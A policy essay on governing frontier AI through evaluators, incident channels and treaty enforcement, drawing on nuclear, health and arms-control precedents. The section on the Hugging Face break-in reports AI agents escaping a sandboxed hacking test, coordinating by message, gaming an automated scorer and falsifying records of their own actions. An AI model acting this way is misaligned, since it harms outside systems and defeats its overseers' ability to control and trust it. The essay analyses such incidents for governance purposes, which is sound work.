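Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are "hostages of one another", as nuclear utilities were, and could learn from how those utilities regulated themselves. An AI disaster would probably expose every developer to public anger and strict laws. But in 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so they could lend each other engineers and tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and one that had a smaller accident might lose customers to the others. They are unlikely to let a rival's engineers watch them train a model, so they need evaluators from outside the industry.

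Congress could give frontier AI developers more of a stake in each other's safety by copying the nuclear insurance rule and making them all share the cost of a large accident. A careful company would then have good reason to complain about a careless one. Defining an AI accident would be harder than defining a nuclear one. Careful companies would also object to paying for others' mistakes, though nuclear utilities have accepted the same arrangement since the 1970s.

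The United States also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. No federal agency has general authority to shut down a developer's training runs, and the auditors under the White House Accord don't have to report their findings to the government. The EU can require a company to withdraw a model from its market, but the company could still use the model internally. If Anthropic ignored an evaluator, the evaluator could do little beyond criticizing the company publicly.

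**Independence.** In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But INPO's inspectors also came from the industry they inspected, and it probably mattered more that no single plant's managers could get rid of them. METR is in a weaker position because it needs Anthropic's permission to continue, and Anthropic could withdraw that permission after a harsh report.

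Inspectors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" AI is premature, because companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. AI evaluators are therefore less like chemical inspectors looking for a molecule than like the bank examiners of 2007, who had to judge risks that the banks did not understand. Until the science improves, evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they safely can, so that other researchers can find the errors in it.

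### Whether the industry should regulate itself

Critics think the bank comparison leaves out the government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that examiners work inside banks because the law requires it. He also argues that evaluators who earn as much as Anthropic's engineers depend on the company's money, while those who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

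Companies' own controls can also fail for a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but an outsider checking whether the filters were running might have noticed much sooner.

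Supporters of voluntary evaluation reply that governments don't yet have the staff or access to do it themselves. The companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models and hold nearly all the relevant data. A new regulator could take years to set up, while METR's team is already at work. Amodei also wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, so it is unfair to call his plan pure self-regulation.

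Governments are short of AI expertise, but Britain's AI Security Institute has hired capable researchers and found serious problems in a leading company's models. The United States also had a weak nuclear regulator after Three Mile Island, and it strengthened that regulator, the NRC, while the industry created its own inspection body, INPO. Voluntary evaluators are a sensible start for AI, but they would be much stronger if a law guaranteed their access and stopped companies from choosing or dismissing them.

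Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A compulsory levy on frontier developers would deal with much of Karpf's objection about pay. A hundred evaluators earning $400,000 each, roughly the pay he has seen advertised for entry-level jobs at Anthropic, would cost $40 million a year. That is a fifth of what Anthropic alone expects to spend each year on its partnership with Accenture. Banking has a partial remedy for the revolving door. In 2004, after the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank took a job there, Congress required senior examiners to wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they had recently supervised.

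## Reporting accidents and warning rivals

An evaluator inside an AI company may discover that a model has broken into someone else's computers, but this helps protect other countries only if someone tells them. Governments have had a warning system for nuclear crises since 1963, and they later set up others for reactor accidents and disease outbreaks. These systems don't require anyone to give up a weapon or a product, so they look like the easiest part of the older agreements to copy. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company took nine days to discover that its agents were responsible.

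| System | What triggers a report | Who receives it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | A leader's decision | The other leader | Nothing |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | A release of radioactive material that could affect another country's safety | The IAEA and countries at risk | Details of the accident and answers to questions |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 version | An outbreak that meets two of four criteria, or any case of four listed diseases | The World Health Organization (WHO), within 24 hours of the country's assessment | Further reports and answers to WHO's questions |

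### The hotline and its first crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline that opened in August 1963 was much faster. It used teleprinters because leaders talking by telephone could misunderstand each other or answer too hastily. Operators tested it every hour.

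The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used the line in a crisis on 5 June 1967, hours after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. He and President Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* on 8 June, Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the American aircraft heading there were only going to investigate, which probably prevented a misunderstanding. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer. The fighting stopped that day.

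The 1963 agreement left each leader to decide what counted as an emergency. The two countries first promised in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems.

A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The Chinese ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A government may stay silent because it is still working out what happened, or because it thinks talking would make it look weak.

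### Reactor accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station found radioactive contamination. Poland began giving children iodine the next day, but iodine protects best when taken before exposure or within a few hours of it.

Under the convention that followed, a government must give notice "forthwith" of an accident's time, place and nature. But the country that had the accident judges whether the release could matter to anyone else, and it faces no penalty for not reporting it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak plant processes used nuclear fuel. Russia denied having an accident, and no country reported one. The amounts that reached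 other countries were harmless, so the convention may not have required a report. Admitting an accident can also expose a government to compensation claims and anger at home.

### Disease outbreaks

The WHO rules are much clearer about when a government must report. It must notify WHO within 24 hours if it judges that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: the outbreak is serious, it is unusual, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. If it asks a government about such a report, the government has 24 hours to reply.

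WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019, from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website and from an online service that tracks outbreaks. It asked China for information the next day, and China replied on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but nobody published the sequence until 11 January. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent panel later found that many governments still did little in February, so an earlier warning might not have helped everyone.

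Local officials can hide bad news from their own government too. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease later named COVID-19. Countries that report promptly can suffer for it. When South Africa announced the omicron variant in November 2021, Britain, the European Union and the United States moved within two days to restrict travel from southern Africa.

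### What the United States and China agreed

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not include export controls on chips. The two governments announced an agreement after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week.

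*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the White House and Chinese statements, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which the Chinese version calls an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

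Neither statement defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described the channel as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents. A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

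China appeared to want firmer rules. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a possible agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Negotiators would first define what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do about a government that failed to report. The account argued that the channel must not remain a verbal promise. Its proposed agenda covers more than the United States and the Soviet Union settled in 1963.

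It is unclear whether the November talks took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described them as scheduled for that month and mentioned no outcome. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting or a result by 5 December. As far as the public record shows, the two governments have agreed to create the channel but have not yet set it up.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

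The break-in began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents in training leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
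| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test, and staff on call let the test continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, having told law enforcement, but doesn't know whose agents were responsible |
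| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords in its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. Hugging Face later found that an agent had been in its systems about two and a half days before the main attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

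OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening, but it took much longer to reach that point. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". When the tests restarted, the managers responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood how important the agents' messages were.

Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. In METR's view, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but according to OpenAI's report, they were looking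 for the solutions.

METR also found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it on a small scale. A company that relies on such records could unknowingly send a false report through a warning system.

METR's remit covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's investigation process. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. The records were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

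### Who had to be told

No American AI law clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in. California officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's law (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law covers cases where losing control of a frontier model causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

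Even if the law had applied, the 15-day limit would not have expired until 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law, as published on CounselStack, allows the state to pass such reports to the federal government but doesn't require it to. It also exempts them from public records requests and doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

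The EU's code of practice probably came closest to requiring a report. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI did, promise to tell the AI Office within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. This promise may not cover the more capable of the two models, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

None of these rules required OpenAI to warn a foreign government. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model had already entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics in June, during training and evaluation. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Paris Call's signers have since promised to share information about serious incidents, but they set no deadline for doing so.

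### Whether warnings are the easiest part to copy

Supporters of warning systems can point out that both sides gain from them even if they keep racing. The United States would rather be told that a Chinese model had escaped than discover it in its own power grid, and China would want the same warning about an American model. Neither has to slow down, open a data centre to inspectors or believe the other's promises about future conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline when they could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests.

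Sending a warning still harms the sender, because it reveals that a developer's security failed and may reveal what its newest model can do. Suppose the lost secrets and embarrassment amount to 5 units of harm. If the sender stays silent, its rival has a probability *q* of discovering the intrusion and tracing it. The rival would mistake one in five such discoveries for an attack, which would do the sender 100 units of harm. A warning prevents this mistake. Silence therefore does 20*q* units of harm on average, so warning is better only if *q* is above 25%. With these numbers, governments would report the incidents they expected their rivals to uncover and hide the rest. The Soviet Union's conduct after Chernobyl fits this pattern.

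Developers would give up less by sending short warnings. The 1986 convention doesn't require countries to share a reactor's blueprints, and an AI alert could be limited to which systems the agents had reached, how to block them and whether the developer had stopped them. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Better detection by potential victims would also help, since it raises *q*.

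Warnings also require more trust than their supporters suggest, because a government could launch a cyberattack deliberately and call it an accident. Matching passwords, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, can show where an attack came from, but not whether anyone intended it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A Chinese general looking at the same evidence might not reach the same conclusion.

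A company that reports an accident may be giving evidence to people who will sue it. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026), and sued it in November. METR admits it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected its judgements during drafting and editing.

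Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots who accidentally break a rule and report it to a confidential NASA system within ten days have usually avoided a penalty, unless the case involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that report near misses, while leaving them liable when their agents break into someone else's systems.

A rule requiring companies to report near misses could have made a difference in July. When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, even a short one has no effect until the company notices the incident. Anthropic, too, found its models' break-ins only by searching old records. But OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal system. If it had been required to report that within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the main attack on Hugging Face. Officials could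 then have asked why the tests had restarted. They might also have missed the report among hundreds of trivial ones, so the rule would need a threshold, such as an agent gaining administrator control of a system outside its test.

The US–China channel could deal with some unnoticed incidents if it carried questions as well as warnings, with a 24-hour deadline for replies like the WHO's. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked on 16 July whether an American developer was behind the attack, and Washington could have asked each of its few frontier developers the same day. OpenAI needed only about a day to find the answer once the alert of 19 July prompted it to look.

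## What happens when a party breaks the rules or leaves

Inspectors and warning channels can reveal violations, but governments must then decide how to respond. So far the outcome has depended mostly on who the offender was and how much it wanted what the rules forbade. Funding and trade restrictions brought Russia back into compliance with the ozone treaty in the 1990s. North Korea left the NPT and built a nuclear weapon, and the United States has withdrawn from several agreements without a formal penalty. An AI agreement would be hardest to enforce against the United States or China, where nearly all frontier developers are based.

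### From an inspector's finding to sanctions

IAEA inspectors report to the agency's director general, who reports to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but only with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are also the five recognised nuclear powers.

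The IAEA can do little by itself beyond cutting off technical help and suspending a country's membership rights. Enforcement therefore depends on what individual governments want, especially the most powerful ones, as *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out. The NPT doesn't set penalties for specific violations, and the Security Council doesn't have to act on a referral, so governments argue about how to respond in each new case.

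### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste, the government refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April. China opposed sanctions, and the council only asked North Korea to reconsider.

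North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day.

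A party leaving the treaty must give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Flatoff (2026) calls the exit illegal in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*. The IAEA's board referred the case to the council again in February 2003, and the council again did nothing. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. The council imposed sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the first referral.

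Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months. But governments had not agreed in advance how to respond, and by the time they acted, North Korea had a nuclear weapon, which made it much harder to threaten.

### Iran

Sanctions helped change Iran's behaviour for a while. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006. Under the 2015 deal with six major powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

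The deal contained a rule known as snapback. If a participant reported a serious breach, the old sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) describes this as a "reverse veto", because a permanent member could block continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

But nothing in the Iran nuclear deal penalised a participant for leaving. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran had complied (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in stages. By 2021, it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons.

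| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel begins bombing Iran, on the day inspectors had planned to visit the plant |
| 28 September 2025 | UN sanctions return after Britain, France and Germany trigger snapback |
| November 2025 | The board demands information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancels an agreement on resuming inspections |
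| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel begin a second war against Iran |
| 9 September 2026 | The board refers Iran to the Security Council |
| 17 September 2026 | Russia and China veto an extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions |

Snapback automatically restored the UN sanctions on Iran, as designed, but only on paper, because customs officers and banks still have to apply them. In September 2025, four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the United Nations record. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia now maintains that the underlying resolution expired that October and that the council has finished with the matter.

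The U.N. nuclear watchdog's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 15 months after its finding against Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) reports that the vote was 23 to 3 and says new penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. Iran's ambassador replied that the war had made inspections impossible.

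By 19 November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, about 440 kg before the bombing, remains unaccounted for. The IAEA's director general has said it could be enough for ten bombs. The agency also doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

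Iran is still a party to the NPT. In March, a member of its parliament introduced a bill to leave, and members were still debating an exit in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Analysts cited in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) think the threat to leave may give Iran more leverage than leaving would.

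In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet the bombing went ahead. He favours a similar agency for AI but thinks it could not settle what to do about a country that rejects the rules.

Force is a poor substitute for an agreed penalty. The bombing wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, but it also meant that inspectors no longer knew where the uranium was. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, warned in April that the war might have made Iran's leaders more determined to get a bomb. Attacking a rival's data centres would carry a similar risk, because the attacker could destroy the chips but would not know how many copies of the model's weights had survived.

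### Syria and the veto

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Inspectors oversaw the removal of the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared. Syria had not declared everything, and UN-backed investigators blamed it for another sarin attack in April 2017. That November, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

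The convention's members got around Russia's Security Council veto by acting through their own organisation in The Hague, where no member has a veto. In 2018, they voted to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. But Russia could still block tougher measures in the Security Council, so Syria's government lost little beyond its vote in The Hague. Inspectors got proper cooperation only after rebels overthrew that government in December 2024.

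### How the ozone treaty handled Russia

Under the Montreal Protocol, a committee of ten governments looks into missed targets. A country can report itself, and the committee first asks why the country has fallen behind. The parties can then offer money and technical help, issue a warning, or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade controlled chemicals with other members.

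In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons. Its economy had collapsed and its factories could not afford to convert. The other parties supported international funding for Russia but made it depend on a phase-out plan and yearly progress reports. They also limited its exports of the chemicals mainly to other former Soviet republics, over Russian objections. The money came slowly, partly because donors held it back until Russia supplied missing data. Donors later paid factories to stop production, which ended in December 2000, nearly five years late.

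This procedure worked because Russia was short of money and had no strategic reason to want chlorofluorocarbons. A similar one could work for a small AI developer that can't afford to protect its model weights, or a country with too few inspectors. It would be much less effective with a government that breaks an AI agreement to get ahead.

Exposure alone is sometimes enough to make a great power comply. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chlorofluorocarbon had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell without any formal penalty against China. But China had already agreed to the ban, and the offenders were small factories that mattered little to its economy.

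### Leaving legally

A party that dislikes the rules can often avoid a penalty by leaving. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. Canada's emissions were far above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it was withdrawing. Its environment minister put the cost of complying at 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the final emissions accounting, so Canada never faced the penalty.

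| Exit | Timing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada from Kyoto | Announced 2011, effective 2012 | Never rejoined, but belongs to the Paris Agreement |
| United States from Paris | Out from November 2020 to February 2021, and again since January 2026 | Outside |
| United States from the 1992 climate convention | Announced January 2026 | Still a party, because leaving takes a year from formal notice |
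| United States from the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries | Announced January 2026, with immediate effect | Outside |
| Russia from New START inspections | Halted in 2022, participation suspended in 2023 | Treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force |

No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement the first time, so a treaty can survive the exit of a leading power. New START could not survive in the same way because it had only two parties, the United States and Russia. It limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. After Russia suspended its participation, both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States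 did too, but the two governments made no binding agreement before the treaty expired.

Notice periods, which voluntary accords lack, give other parties time to negotiate or prepare. The NPT's three months would be very short for AI. In the earlier example, 32,000 chips could complete a large training run in 90 days, so a country could announce its exit and have a new model by the day its exit took effect. An AI treaty could keep inspectors in place during the notice period and cut off a party's access to rented computing as soon as it gave notice.

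### What could enforce AI commitments

Most of the available penalties apply to companies, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an important test of one. The state sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California could sue even though its AI law had not required OpenAI to report the incident.

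A court can award money and order a company to change how it works. It can also make the company hand over internal records, which no voluntary accord does. But lawsuits take years and usually start after the harm, and OpenAI will have several newer generations of models before a final judgment. If California wins, the threat of similar suits may change other developers' behaviour more than the judgment changes OpenAI's.

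Governments can also punish a company by no longer buying from it, but they can do this over any conduct they dislike, not only carelessness. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using them for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

A licence to train would be stronger than either, because the developer would have to satisfy the government before it built a dangerous model. Amodei's proposed power to block risky training runs comes close to this. But a government that had decided to race would grant the licence.

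| Penalty | Binds a company | Binds a state | Would reach a leading power that defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Somewhat, through customers and staff | Somewhat | Rarely on something it considers vital |
| Fines | Yes, where it does business | No | No |
| Lawsuits by US states | Yes, usually after harm | No | No |
| Loss of government contracts | If it depends on them | No | No |
| Licences to train | Yes, before harm | No, since states issue them | No |
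| Denial of chips | Yes | If it relies on imports | China in part, the United States hardly at all |
| Rivals ending their own restraint | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can still catch up |

American states could still restrain a private developer if the White House wanted to race, unless Congress overrode their laws. They could do little about a secret federal project. Allies have some leverage because the United States depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, but they would be reluctant to use that leverage because they depend on American protection.

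That leaves the threat in the table's last row, which also held the Cold War's two-party treaties together. Suppose two countries play the original prisoner's dilemma once a month for ten months. If both restrain themselves, each earns 3 a month, or 30 in total. A cheater earns 4 a month until its rival notices and starts racing too, and 2 a month after that. If the rival notices after *k* months, the cheater earns

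4*k* + 2(10 − *k*) = 20 + 2*k*

Cheating therefore benefits a party only if it stays hidden for more than five months. The calculation assumes the rival can catch up once it notices the cheating. If a few months of secret work gave the cheater a permanent lead, the threat would not deter it. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, but that the most dangerous activities may take months.

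### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets rules against money laundering, thinks the United States and China could agree on AI limits without trusting each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they negotiate when to brake and leave aside how fast AI should move in general. They would first agree on a list of warning signs:

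- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- methods of development that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing

If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause specified steps. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying makes sense.

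Better detection can partly make up for a weaker penalty, and vice versa. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party gains one point by racing while its rival holds back. If inspectors catch 90% of cheats, a penalty of just over 1.1 points removes the temptation, but if they catch 30%, the penalty must be more than 3.3 points.

The best part of the plan is that governments would agree on how to respond before anyone broke the rules, which they failed to do with North Korea. But most of the warning signs are visible only inside the companies. Even METR, which Anthropic invited in, could not publish much of its best evidence. Only the use of computing power is fairly easy to observe from outside. For a pact to work, each side would have to trust the evidence, even if it did not trust the other side's intentions.

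Wagman draws on finance for the penalties in an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026). She suggests that expert panels should assess countries and companies, with market access for those that comply and rising costs for those that don't. FATF works roughly this way. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become warier of doing business with them, though FATF itself can't fine anyone. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. Pakistan spent four years on the list and tightened its laws to get off it.

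FATF has been much gentler with powerful countries. In 2016, its assessors gave the United States their lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF never put the country on its grey list. After Russia invaded Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not put it on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. North Korea and Iran are on the stricter black list, but being listed has not made either country give up its nuclear programme.

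Wagman's model would therefore probably work on countries that host data centres, such as Malaysia, and on companies that want to sell abroad. Using it against the United States or China would require a coalition willing to lose business with one of the world's two largest economies. She concedes that an understanding between the two countries is essential.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes delaying red lines until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. That order is more realistic because the two governments have not yet publicly defined what counts as an incident for their warning channel. It is also slow, so negotiators could start drafting Wagman's list of warning signs in the meantime.

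### Whether a weak agreement is worse than none

Critics of unenforceable agreements argue that they restrain only honest parties. The best evidence for this is the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which outsiders understood only after scientists defected. The United States had already given up its own programme. But the Soviet Union would probably have built the weapons without the treaty too, so the harm came mainly from any false confidence the treaty gave other governments.

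Weak agreements have sometimes held without enforcement. The United States never ratified a 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but both countries broadly observed its limits until 1986 because each preferred them to a faster arms race.

Some agreements have also become stronger. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and it had no inspectors. Nearly seventy years later, the Chemical Weapons Convention banned possession and added inspections. Under the trade agreement of 1947, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. When the World Trade Organization replaced that system in 1995, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Snapback later reversed the default in the same way. But the United States then refused to approve new judges for the organisation's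 appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to this body, which has no judges.

People are more likely to remember weak agreements that grew stronger than those that didn't, so these examples can't show how often weak agreements improve. They do suggest that an agreement improves when it has regular meetings and a way to reveal violations, and when its strongest members want it to work.

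A weak agreement does the most damage when a party gives up something important and can't see whether others have done the same. The White House Accord and the Paris Call commit their signatories to so little that nobody is likely to fall dangerously behind by keeping them. A secret or unverified promise by the United States and China to stop at a certain level of AI capability would be much more dangerous, because the side that kept it could lose its lead before learning that the other had broken it.
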